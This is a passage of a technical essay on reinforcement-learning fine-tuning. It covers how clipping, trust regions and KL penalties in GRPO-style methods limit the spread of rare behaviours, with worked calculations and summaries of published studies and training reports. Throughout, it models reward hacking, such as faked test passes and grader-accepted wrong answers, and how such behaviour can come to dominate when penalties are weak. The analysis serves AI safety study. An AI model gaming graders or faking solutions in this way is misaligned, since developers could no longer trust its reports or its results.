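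The direction of the change mattered too. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's output varied but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but performance later fell as the output became less varied. Removing both worked best. On this evidence, clipping slows learning mainly by limiting changes to rare tokens, and a behaviour that pretraining made unlikely would have to start with those tokens.

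However, rare tokens can also grow when common ones shrink, because probabilities must sum to 1. For example, a single token might decide between an honest solution and a faked one, with honesty at 99% and cheating at 1%. If the honest attempts fail and get negative advantages, clipping allows the honest token to fall to 80% in one batch. The cheating token then rises to 20%, even though its ratio would be far outside the clipping range if the batch contained it. TRPO's budget of 0.01 nats would have stopped the same update when the cheating token reached about 3%.

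### From one in a million to one half

An idealised case shows how slowly clipping could make a rare behaviour grow. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, every batch rewards it, and its probability grows by at most 1.2 times per batch. After n batches the probability is at most

0.000001 × 1.2ⁿ

This reaches one half when n = 72, or when n = 54 if the upper limit is 1.28, as in some newer methods. With the limit at 1.2, the growth looks negligible for most of the 72 batches, since the probability is still below 1% after 50.

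In this case, clipping slows the behaviour's growth but doesn't cap its final strength. Training runs often last for hundreds of batches, so the behaviour would still have time to reach full strength.

Real runs can be much faster because ratios can exceed the limit. If a token's probability started at one in a million and grew fourfold per batch, as some of the ratios in the robot experiments would allow, it would pass one half after 10 batches. A rare token's probability can also rise quickly when training suppresses a dominant alternative. If a competing token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.792, the lowest value in the range, the combined probability of the remaining tokens grows about 21-fold in a single batch. A token at one in a million would share in that growth even if the model had never sampled it.

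Growth also compounds across tokens. Suppose the behaviour requires six tokens in a row, each with a probability of 10% given the ones before. Their joint probability is again one in a million. But clipping applies to each token separately, so the sequence can become 1.2⁶ ≈ 3 times as probable per batch. Its probability reaches one half after 12 batches instead of 72. Most behaviours we would call dispositions involve many tokens, so the single-token figure is a poor estimate for them.

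Real runs can also be much slower, because the model has to produce a behaviour before reward can reinforce it. Qi and colleagues' largest runs used 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses to each, or 4,096 responses. If each response offers one chance to produce the token, it will first appear after 244 batches on average. If its probability is multiplied by 1.2 after each batch in which it appears and otherwise stays the same, it would take about 1,500 batches on average to reach one half.

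Nearly all of the extra time is spent waiting for the behaviour to appear, which clipping does not affect. A behaviour that starts at 1% appears about 41 times in a batch of that size, so it has almost no such delay. If a rare behaviour has not emerged by the end of a run, this calculation suggests that lack of sampling is a more likely reason than the clipping range.

### What the newer rules let through

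GRPO normally keeps PPO's clipping rule. Its successors change which updates lose their gradient, mostly to help the model learn rare tokens faster or to make training collapse less often.

DAPO's objective sets the two ends of the clipping range separately, replacing 1 − ε and 1 + ε with 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high (Lian, 2025, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*). Typical values are 0.2 for ε_low and 0.28 for ε_high. The higher upper limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise somewhat further, but a token whose probability would otherwise rise a hundredfold still loses its gradient almost immediately.

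GSPO applies one ratio to the whole response. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the response's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old policy, raised to the power of one over the response's length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The clipping range is narrow, from about 0.9997 to 1.0004, but it limits only the mean. In a response of 10,000 tokens, one token could become about 55 times as probable before the response reached the upper limit, if the other tokens' probabilities stayed the same.

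CISPO caps the weight that a token's ratio gives to the update but never removes the gradient, so the token's probability can keep moving in the rewarded direction at any ratio. Qi and colleagues set the cap at 3 or 5, and CISPO runs collapsed in some of their tests.

DPPO removes the gradient when the policy has moved too far in absolute terms. Its simplest form compares the sampled token's old and new probabilities and removes the gradient when they differ by more than a set threshold, either 0.15 or 0.2. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is well below both thresholds. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a difference of 0.19, which is above the 0.15 threshold but below the 0.2 one.

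Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace clipping with a quadratic penalty. For each token the objective is

r × A − |A| × (r − 1)² / (2ε)

With a positive advantage, the push on r is proportional to 1 − (r − 1)/ε. It weakens steadily as r rises and reaches zero at r = 1 + ε. Beyond that point it reverses, so this penalty, unlike clipping, pulls r back toward the range.

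The table applies each rule to the same two changes, where the rare token appears in a good response and the common token in a bad one.

| Method | Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Common token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | No gradient beyond 1.2-fold | Passes |
| DAPO, range 0.8 to 1.28 | No gradient beyond 1.28-fold | Passes |
| GSPO, 10,000-token response, other tokens unchanged | No gradient beyond about 55-fold | Passes |
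| CISPO | Passes, with a cap on the weight | Passes |
| DPPO, limit 0.15 | Passes | No gradient beyond a fall of 0.15 |
| Quadratic penalty, ε = 0.2 | Pulled back beyond 1.2-fold | Passes, but the push has faded to 4% |

DPPO is better justified in theory as a trust region, but it restrains rare behaviours far less than PPO clipping does. With a DPPO limit of 0.15, a token with a probability of one in a million could rise to 15% in one batch and pass 50% in the fourth. Under a 1.2-fold limit, passing 50% would take 72 batches. The slow growth of rare behaviours is therefore a side effect of measuring change by ratios. Anyone who relies on this slow growth for safety should expect it to be less dependable in newer methods, because the researchers developing them regard it as a defect and are trying to remove it.

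Not every method described as a soft trust region limits change in this way. Dwyer and colleagues blend the updated policy's probabilities with the old policy's before calculating the ratio. Their derivation shows that this only multiplies the unclipped gradient by a constant slightly below 1. The blended policy does stay closer to the old one, but the unblended policy generates the next batch, and its gradient never fades or reverses.

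The experiments with the quadratic penalty offer some evidence that a stricter limit can slow learning without lowering the final reward, as TROLL's tighter KL limits did. On maths problems, Çağatan and colleagues found that GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes per batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. With the quadratic penalty, training stayed stable for longer, and reward rose more slowly at first but eventually reached a comparable level.

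Their RLHF experiments are harder to fit into this pattern. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using either clipping or the quadratic penalty. In one pair of runs without a KL penalty towards the reference model, both trained models won about 16% of comparisons on a test of general helpfulness. On a test of following explicit instructions, the starting model scored 59.6, the model trained with clipping scored 44.1, and the model trained with the quadratic penalty scored 54.2.

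The rule for individual updates thus considerably affected how much of an earlier ability survived, even though neither run penalized distance from the starting model. Each run used a single training recipe of fixed length, so the gap might have closed with more training. Still, the result suggests that when a model can raise its reward in several ways, a limit on each update may affect which of them it learns as well as how fast it learns.

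### Random rewards and the dispute about clipping bias

Clipping may also change a model when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

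A random reward is as likely to give a response a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the expected gradient is zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping biases the average update towards the old policy. When a token's ratio is above 1.2, clipping blocks updates that would raise it further but keeps those that would lower it. Below 0.8, it does the reverse.

This push affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1, so clipping never blocks an update that raises it. A rare token passes 1.2 easily and then receives only downward pushes. On this account, training over many batches favours whatever the model already tends to do. As training went on, the share of Qwen2.5-Math's responses that reasoned by writing out computer code rose from about 65% to over 90%.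 Code-style reasoning happened to go with correct answers in this model, so its accuracy rose too.

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the effect of clipping, either by switching it off or by taking only one gradient step on each batch. The random rewards then produced no reliable improvement.

Later papers dispute how much this explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to contamination, meaning that the test problems were probably in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards did not.

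Contamination explains why the gains appeared in this model and on this test, but not how a random reward brings out memorised answers. Clipping could still be the mechanism, though *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to supply a useful learning signal. The paper argues that under random rewards clipping mainly makes the model's output less varied, and that whether accuracy rises depends on the model and the problems.

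The two sides disagree about accuracy, but both accept that clipping can make a model more confident in what it already does. That would favour pretrained tendencies over new ones, as the claim about weak goals predicts. But it would favour harmful tendencies as much as harmless ones if both were already common. The effect also depends on taking several gradient steps per batch.

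## The KL penalty: what closeness to a reference permits

Unlike trust regions and clipping, the KL penalty measures change from a fixed reference model, so it can affect where training ends as well as how it gets there. If a run reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, we can calculate that endpoint exactly.

### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training with the penalty maximises

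J(π) = average of r(y) over responses drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

where β, the KL coefficient, is the charge per nat. Writing out the KL divergence turns this into a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))]

An algorithm can therefore apply the penalty by adjusting the reward for each response. If a response is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference, its reward falls by 0.69β, and if it is half as probable, its reward rises by the same amount.

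To find the best policy, differentiate J with respect to each π(y), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y)) − β + λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every response. At the optimum, reward minus penalty must therefore also be the same for every response, or moving some probability from one response to another would raise J. Solving for π gives the formula that the section on trust regions stated without proof:

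π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which sets out this derivation, describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same result by rearranging the objective:

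J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π\*. That divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. If the model cannot represent π\* exactly, maximising penalised reward still minimises the divergence among the policies it can represent.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

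The formula for π\* has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y) / β) as the evidence.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. If β is 1, then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π\* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. The trained model would write the way the reference model does when its text is inoffensive.

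A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.05, the formula raises the probability of acceptance to the power of 20, as if twenty independent readers all had to accept the text. A text that one reader would accept 90% of the time then gets a weight of only 0.12. Enough evidence can overturn almost any prior, so calling the result a Bayesian update doesn't imply that it stays near the prior.

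Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, and loses the variety of the original model. The penalty makes the target a whole distribution instead. They also distinguish training that fails because the target is bad from training that fails because the model doesn't match the target. Safety researchers disagree about how much reassurance the Bayesian reading offers, but this distinction is useful either way.

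### Responses with equal reward keep their odds

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = ref(a) / ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the odds are the same as under the reference for every value of β.

Suppose on a coding prompt the reference model writes an honest solution that passes the tests 20% of the time, an honest solution that fails 79% of the time, and a faked pass 1% of the time. The grader gives 1 for any pass and 0 for a failure. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy passes more than 99.9% of the time, and one pass in 21 is fake, the same share as in the reference model. The overall rate of faking has risen from 1% to 4.8%, but only because the failed honest attempts have almost disappeared. Lowering β further would barely change this rate. Dymetman calls the limit as β approaches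 zero the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to responses the grader accepts.

This is the best theoretical support for the claim that pretrained dispositions still control a model's behavior after RL. Reward determines which responses remain likely, and the reference model determines their relative probabilities. A model that was mostly honest before RL stays mostly honest wherever honest work earns the same reward as cheating.

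Even a small difference in reward can remove this protection. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, their example of a low coefficient, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the grader gave a bonus of 0.01 for tidy code and only the faked passes were tidy, the optimal policy would fake 99.9% of the time.

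A harder prompt has the same effect without any bonus. If the reference model cannot solve the problem honestly, faking is the only way to earn the reward. This is the faulty-grader case from the section on trust regions, where the rate of cheating rose from 1% to 99.6% at β = 0.1.

### A behaviour that starts at one in a million

The formula also applies to whole classes of responses. Suppose every response that shows some behaviour earns Δ more than every response that doesn't. The optimum then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(Δ / β).

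If the behaviour has a prior probability of one in a million and Δ = 1, its final probability is three in a million when β is 1, about 2% when β is 0.1, and 99.8% when β is 0.05. The table shows the same calculation for other priors.

| Prior probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | Reaches one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | β = 0.22 |
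| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% | β = 0.072 |
| 1 in a trillion | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% | 0.05% | Over 99.99% | β = 0.036 |

The transition is abrupt. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the one-in-a-million behaviour from rare to nearly universal. Making a behaviour ten thousand times rarer under the reference adds only 9.2 to the Δ / β needed for its probability to reach one half.

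Only the ratio of Δ to β matters, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving the coefficient. We can therefore tell little from a value of β until we know the scale of the rewards and the prior. Dymetman makes this point about ordinary success rates. To reach 90% at the optimum, a model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23, while a model that starts at 50% can get there under a stronger penalty, β = 0.45.

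At β = 0.01, a behaviour that adds one unit of reward stays below a probability of one half only if its prior probability is below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Individual texts are often that improbable. For example, a particular text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 37%, is about that unlikely. But a behaviour's prior is the total probability of all the texts that display it, in any wording, so a kind of conduct that people have described in writing is probably far more common than that.

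### The cost in nats

We can use the data-processing inequality to work out how much KL divergence a behaviour requires, whatever algorithm produced it. Under this inequality, sorting outcomes into groups never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. This holds because the divergence over full responses equals the divergence over groups plus the average divergence within each group, and that average is never negative.

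*Mining or Synthesis?* applies this to correct and incorrect answers. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the bound for raising an outcome's probability from α to at least η, where η is above α, is

KL(new ‖ ref) ≥ η ln(η / α) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η) / (1 − α))

If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, raising that probability to one half requires a KL divergence from the reference of at least 6.2 nats per response, and making the behaviour certain requires at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A policy reaches these minimums if it changes how often the behaviour occurs but preserves the relative probabilities of the responses that show it, and likewise of those that don't. The optimal policy does this when all responses within each of these two groups receive the same reward.

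Averaged over a 1,000-token response, 13.8 nats is only 0.014 nats per token. A developer who monitored this average would see very little difference between the model and its reference, even though the model showed a behaviour on every training prompt that the reference showed once in a million responses.

Multiplying the KL divergence in nats by β gives the penalty in units of reward. At β = 0.05, making the behaviour certain adds a penalty of 0.69, which is less than the reward of 1 it gains. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward, so the optimal policy produces the behaviour only 2% of the time.

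*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the same inequality to show that a KL limit on a model's outputs implies the same limit on the actions that follow from them, if the rule that turns outputs into actions stays fixed. A hard cap of 1 nat per response would hold the one-in-a-million behaviour to about 9.5% on any prompt where the cap applied, and a behaviour with a 1% probability under the reference to about 36%. A small cap on KL per response therefore limits behaviour on the prompts where the KL is measured, but the usual penalty sets no such cap.

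### Which behaviours the penalty restrains, and when

At the optimum, the KL penalty protects mainly against behaviours whose probability under the reference model (the prior) is very low relative to the extra reward they earn, Δ. It keeps a rare behaviour's probability below one half if β × ln(1 / prior) is greater than Δ. It offers almost no protection against a harmful behaviour that the reference model already shows once in a hundred responses, unless β is large or Δ is small.

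The relevant prior is the behaviour's probability under the reference policy on the particular prompt. A behaviour might occur in 1% of responses to one prompt in ten thousand and never on other prompts. Its average frequency would be one in a million, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would produce it in 99.6% of responses to the prompts where it occurs.

The penalty also bears on the distinction between weaker and more gradual goals. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of the behaviour. The push on that parameter is proportional to

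Δ − β × (the rise in log-odds since the start)

The second term is zero at the start, so the penalty doesn't slow the first updates. The penalty grows as the behaviour spreads, and the behaviour stops spreading once its log-odds have risen by Δ / β. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty cancels half of the push when the log-odds have risen by 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. A KL penalty can therefore make a goal weaker at the end of training, but it does little to delay the goal's first appearance.

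### GRPO's penalty has a different optimum

All of this assumes that the algorithm follows the gradient of the stated objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked through GRPO's original formulas and found that it does not optimise this objective, although Dymetman describes it as doing precisely that.

GRPO applies the penalty differently, by estimating KL(π ‖ ref) from sampled responses and differentiating the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not. Near the old policy, the gradient matches that of the opposite divergence, KL(ref ‖ π), which barely penalizes adding new behaviour. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one half makes KL(π ‖ ref) 6.2 nats but KL(ref ‖ π) only 0.69 nats.

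The other difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges reward differences when the successful behaviour is rare. If only one response in a million succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.001, so a success gets an advantage of about 1,000.

Vojnovic and Yun show that for a prompt with two possible answers and very large groups, the better answer ends with a probability of at least 1 / (1 + β²), given any nonzero prior. At β = 0.04, then the default in Hugging Face's training library, this minimum is 99.8%. Even at β = 1 it is 50%, whereas the standard objective would leave a behaviour with a one-in-a-million prior at 0.0003%. With groups of two, the minimum is 1 − β, or 96% at β = 0.04.

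These results ignore clipping and describe a policy that further training no longer changes. They also average over all possible groups. In a real run, a one-in-a-million answer may stay rare whatever the penalty, because it is so seldom sampled (see the section on clipping).

### When a model cannot represent the optimum

The closed-form optimum assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each prompt independently. Training cannot do this in a real network, so the network may be unable to reach the optimum.

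In a very small example by Dymetman, responses consist of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the grader accepts those whose first and last symbols match. The starting model's responses pass about 35% of the time. The trained model can use only the previous symbol to choose the next one, so it has no access to the first symbol when it writes the last.

The filtered model would spread its probability over all nine acceptable responses, but training at β = 0.2 put 97% on the three that repeat a single symbol, because copying the previous symbol always satisfies the grader. The other six earned the same reward and together hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability, yet training left them with almost no probability. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone.

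The odds between equally rewarded responses changed here because the model could not raise its success rate without changing them. At a small β, a gain in success outweighs almost any loss of closeness. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a theorem about them. GX-Chen and colleagues explain lost variety differently, though both explanations can be true of the same run. In their account, the optimum itself is often concentrated on a few responses, so a model that matches it correctly loses variety.

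### The multiplication experiment

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the prediction about equal rewards in a setting where they could calculate every probability exactly. Their model is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. It answers 64 multiplication prompts, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99.

The grader accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string on each prompt. The experimenters varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from each prompt having its own to all 64 sharing one. The number of errors in the grader stayed the same.

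Supervised training first gave the model an accuracy of 44% and a small tendency to produce the accepted wrong strings. Averaged over prompts, the wrong string had 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers. Since correct and wrong accepted answers earn the same reward, the closed-form optimum leaves this share unchanged for every β. Li and colleagues confirmed this numerically. They averaged the share over prompts because a share pooled over all accepted answers can rise even at the optimum, as prompts with low initial success contribute more accepted answers.

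Then they trained the model for 400 steps with ordinary policy gradients and no KL penalty, using ten random seeds for each setting. At the learning rate their selection rule chose, the wrong share fell from about 13% to 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong string. When all prompts shared one string, it ended at 16.0% on average, but the ten runs ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%. So at this learning rate, the experiment doesn't establish that sharing a wrong string makes its share grow.

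Higher learning rates gave a much clearer result. The table shows the percentage-point change in the wrong share under exact-gradient training with the Adam optimiser and under GRPO-style sampling in groups of eight.

| Training method | Learning rate | A different wrong string on each prompt | One wrong string on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
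| Adam, exact gradients | 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| GRPO-style sampling | 0.0003 | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| GRPO-style sampling | 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| GRPO-style sampling | 0.003 | −7.7 | +86.9 |

The closed-form optimum predicts zero in every cell. A wrong string that all prompts share always does better than one specific to a prompt, but whether either grows or shrinks depends on the learning rate, which doesn't appear in the formula for the optimum.

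### How shared parameters change the outcome

Suppose the grader accepts 97 as an answer to 7 × 8 but to no other prompt. The model sometimes writes 97 on other prompts, where it gets a negative advantage. Because all prompts use the same parameters, the resulting updates also lower the probability of 97 on 7 × 8. If the grader accepts 97 on every prompt, none of the updates lowers its probability, and they reinforce one another.

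Li and colleagues derive an approximate rule for when training makes a wrong string more likely. They add up the probability that the model gives the string across prompts, weighting each prompt by how strongly an update there affects the prompt of interest. The string tends to become more likely if the fraction of this total from prompts where the grader accepts it is greater than the model's current success rate with the grader. The success rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread early on and shrink later. The rule leaves out a part of the effect about as large as the part it describes. It predicted the direction of the influence from other prompts in 70% of individual cases.

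To check that sharing the transformer across prompts was responsible, they gave each prompt its own copy. The effect of using the same wrong string on many prompts then almost disappeared. The wrong share rose by 0.2 points each time the number of prompts doubled, compared with 2.1 points for the shared model. When one string was accepted for every prompt, the separate copies reduced the wrong share by 9 points and reached 96% accuracy.

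Even the separate copies did not keep the initial share, because gradient steps, unlike the optimum, don't preserve the odds between equally rewarded answers. A plain policy gradient favours whichever of them is already more probable.

Another experiment compared two repairs to the grader. One removed the wrong string that all prompts shared, and the other removed the wrong strings specific to single prompts. Although both removed the same number of errors, repairing the shared error left the model more accurate, by 8 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 38 points at 0.003.

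### Adding the penalty back

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment with a KL penalty. With a different wrong string on each prompt, raising β to 0.3 brought the change in the wrong share from −10.4 points to zero, as the closed-form optimum predicts. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, about 18 points short of 100%. At most 13 of those 18 points come from wrong answers that the grader accepted. The rest come from answers it rejected, because a penalty this large also limits the success rate.

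The penalty thus worked as expected in theory, but it made the result worse by preserving a flaw in the starting model that ordinary training would have mostly removed. Staying close to a reference helps only if the reference's mixture of rewarded behaviour is better than the one training would produce without the penalty.

The experiment tested the penalty only at a learning rate of 0.001, where the shared wrong string barely grew on average. It did not test the penalty at 0.003, the case that matters most for safety, where the string grew by 60 points. A sufficiently strong penalty ought to prevent that growth if the run gets near its optimum, but nobody has yet shown this in the multiplication task. The setting is also very small, and the experimenters planted the wrong answers during supervised training.

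Results from real code models are closer to the inherited share that the formula predicts, though these runs had no KL penalty. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, using each task's original tests, about three per task, as the reward. Some programs pass these tests but fail a much larger set. In the main model, such programs made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share did not grow in the other two models either.

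An audit of the main model's accepted programs found that about 48% of those that failed the larger test set were wrong, while the rest failed because of faults in the tests or in how they were run. The same kinds of wrong output already appeared in samples from the untrained models. Li and colleagues note that errors specific to single tasks did not become rarer, as they should have if these models behaved like theirs, and that nobody has measured how far the errors overlap across tasks.

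Zhang's main runs lasted 400 steps, and a continuation to 800 showed no growth, though larger models or longer training might still produce it. The models in these runs kept their initial mixture of right and wrong programs without a KL penalty (β = 0), so an inherited mixture after training is not evidence that a KL penalty preserved it.

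## How strongly training runs apply the limits

Many developers of reasoning models now train without a KL penalty, as Zhang did. The penalty was standard when developers first trained chat models on human preferences, but many weakened or dropped it when they turned to automatically checked rewards. They generally kept clipping, often with a looser upper limit.

### The penalty in early RLHF

Lambert traces the KL penalty to dialogue agents that predate the popularity of large language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their runs with the same coefficient sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted the coefficient after every update:

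new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Here e is the gap between the measured divergence and the target, as a fraction of the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. The coefficient β therefore rises by up to 2% per update when the divergence is above the target and falls by up to 2% when it is below. An adaptive coefficient is closer to a cap on total change than a fixed one, because β keeps rising for as long as a large reward keeps the policy beyond the target.

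Later RLHF projects often used a fixed coefficient for the KL penalty. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set this coefficient, β, to 0.02 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The penalty pulled the model towards a fine-tuned model but did not stop it from getting worse at some standard language tests, so they also mixed updates on pretraining text into the RL. These updates pulled the model towards the pretraining data.

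In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic set the KL penalty coefficient β to only 0.001. Their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the reference, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 units of reward, and they suspected that it was unnecessary. Coefficients from different projects are not directly comparable, because each reward model has its own scale. But a KL penalty in a published objective does not necessarily restrain the policy strongly.

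Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026. The larger change came with RLVR.

### DeepSeek-R1: a weak penalty and a moving reference

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, and R1 through alternating stages of supervised fine-tuning and RL. It set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 for both.

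R1-Zero is unusual because its first reference was the pretrained model. DeepSeek replaced that reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty measured departure from the pretrained model for only the first 400 of the run's 10,400 steps.

Clipping was also very loose. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which gives a clipping range of −9 to 11 for the probability ratio. The ratio cannot be negative, so the lower limit never applied. The upper limit removed a token's gradient only after its probability had grown elevenfold. In the idealised case from the section on clipping, a token with a probability of one in a million could pass one half in the sixth batch under this limit, compared with the 72nd under a 1.2-fold limit. DeepSeek chose the value for performance, because a lower one removes the gradient from many tokens and a higher one can make training unstable.

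DeepSeek restricted the influence of its reward models mainly by limiting how long it trained on them. The second RL stage of R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### Removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, removes the KL penalty altogether. In RLHF, the penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point while it is being aligned. The paper argues that this restriction is unnecessary when a model is learning to write long chains of reasoning, because the model can move far from its starting point anyway.

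This explains why a developer might not want the KL penalty, but it doesn't show what removing the penalty does. The published comparison adds five changes to ordinary GRPO one after another, raising the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 30 to 50 points. Removing the KL penalty is not among the five changes. The wider upper clipping limit, which is, accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained.

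Other developers dropped the KL penalty for similar or more practical reasons. *Magistral* (2025) reports that Mistral's first reasoning model diverged substantially under GRPO even with the penalty, and that the compute needed to run a reference model was not justified. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing the penalty improved Xiaomi's model without destabilising training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) used two GPUs, which could not hold both the policy and a reference model. *DeepTool* (2026), on training models to use tools, lists a coefficient of 0 without explanation.

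The Allen Institute for AI also trained without the KL penalty, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this as common practice. The institute's rewards included another language model's judgements of general chat, so the practice has spread beyond answers that a program can check. The institute later extended the RL run of its 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300. It stopped for lack of compute while performance was still improving, which suggests that a long run can remain stable without a KL penalty.

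*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) supports using a KL penalty to limit each update. It trained small models from scratch with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.04. When the reward was sparse and arrived only at the end, removing the penalty made errors increase during training. The penalty measured departure from the policy that had generated the batch, so the result doesn't bear on whether a model should stay near its starting point.

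### Runs that keep it

DeepSeek kept a KL term in its later work but varied its strength by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in areas such as mathematics. DeepSeek also added a second limit, which makes training ignore a response if it has a negative advantage and the policy has already moved too far from the one that generated it. Responses with positive advantages are exempt, so this rule does not slow the growth of rewarded behaviour.

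For its next model, DeepSeek gave KL divergence a different job. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company first trained separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier work. It then combined more than ten of them in a single model by minimising

w₁ × KL(model ‖ specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(model ‖ specialist 2) + …

where the weights w reflect the importance of each specialist. The KL terms pull the final model towards models that reward has already changed. If a specialist had acquired a reward-driven goal, this stage could pass it on together with the specialist's skills, and a low KL divergence would be a sign that the transfer had worked.

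Smaller projects vary in how strongly they apply the limits. *Mind the Domain Gap* (November 2026) keeps a coefficient of 0.01. The table lists the published choices side by side.

| System or study | Date | KL coefficient β | Clipping range | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | 0.02 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Fixed |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
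| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | 0.001 | Up to 11 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | None | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |
| *MiMo* | May 2025 | None | Raised upper limit | None |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | None | Upper limit 1.26 to 1.28 | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies by subject, sometimes 0 | Same distance above and below 1 | Used where β is above 0 |
| *Aryabhata 2* | May 2026 | None | Raised upper limit | None |
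| *Mind the Domain Gap* | November 2026 | 0.01 | 0.8 to 1.3 | Used |

The table covers mostly open models. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their coefficients in 2022, but in March 2025 *DAPO* complained that OpenAI had concealed the key training details of o1, its first reasoning model. The open reports don't show whether the leading closed models train under a KL penalty. They do show that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without one, so an argument that relies on the penalty needs evidence that the run in question used it.

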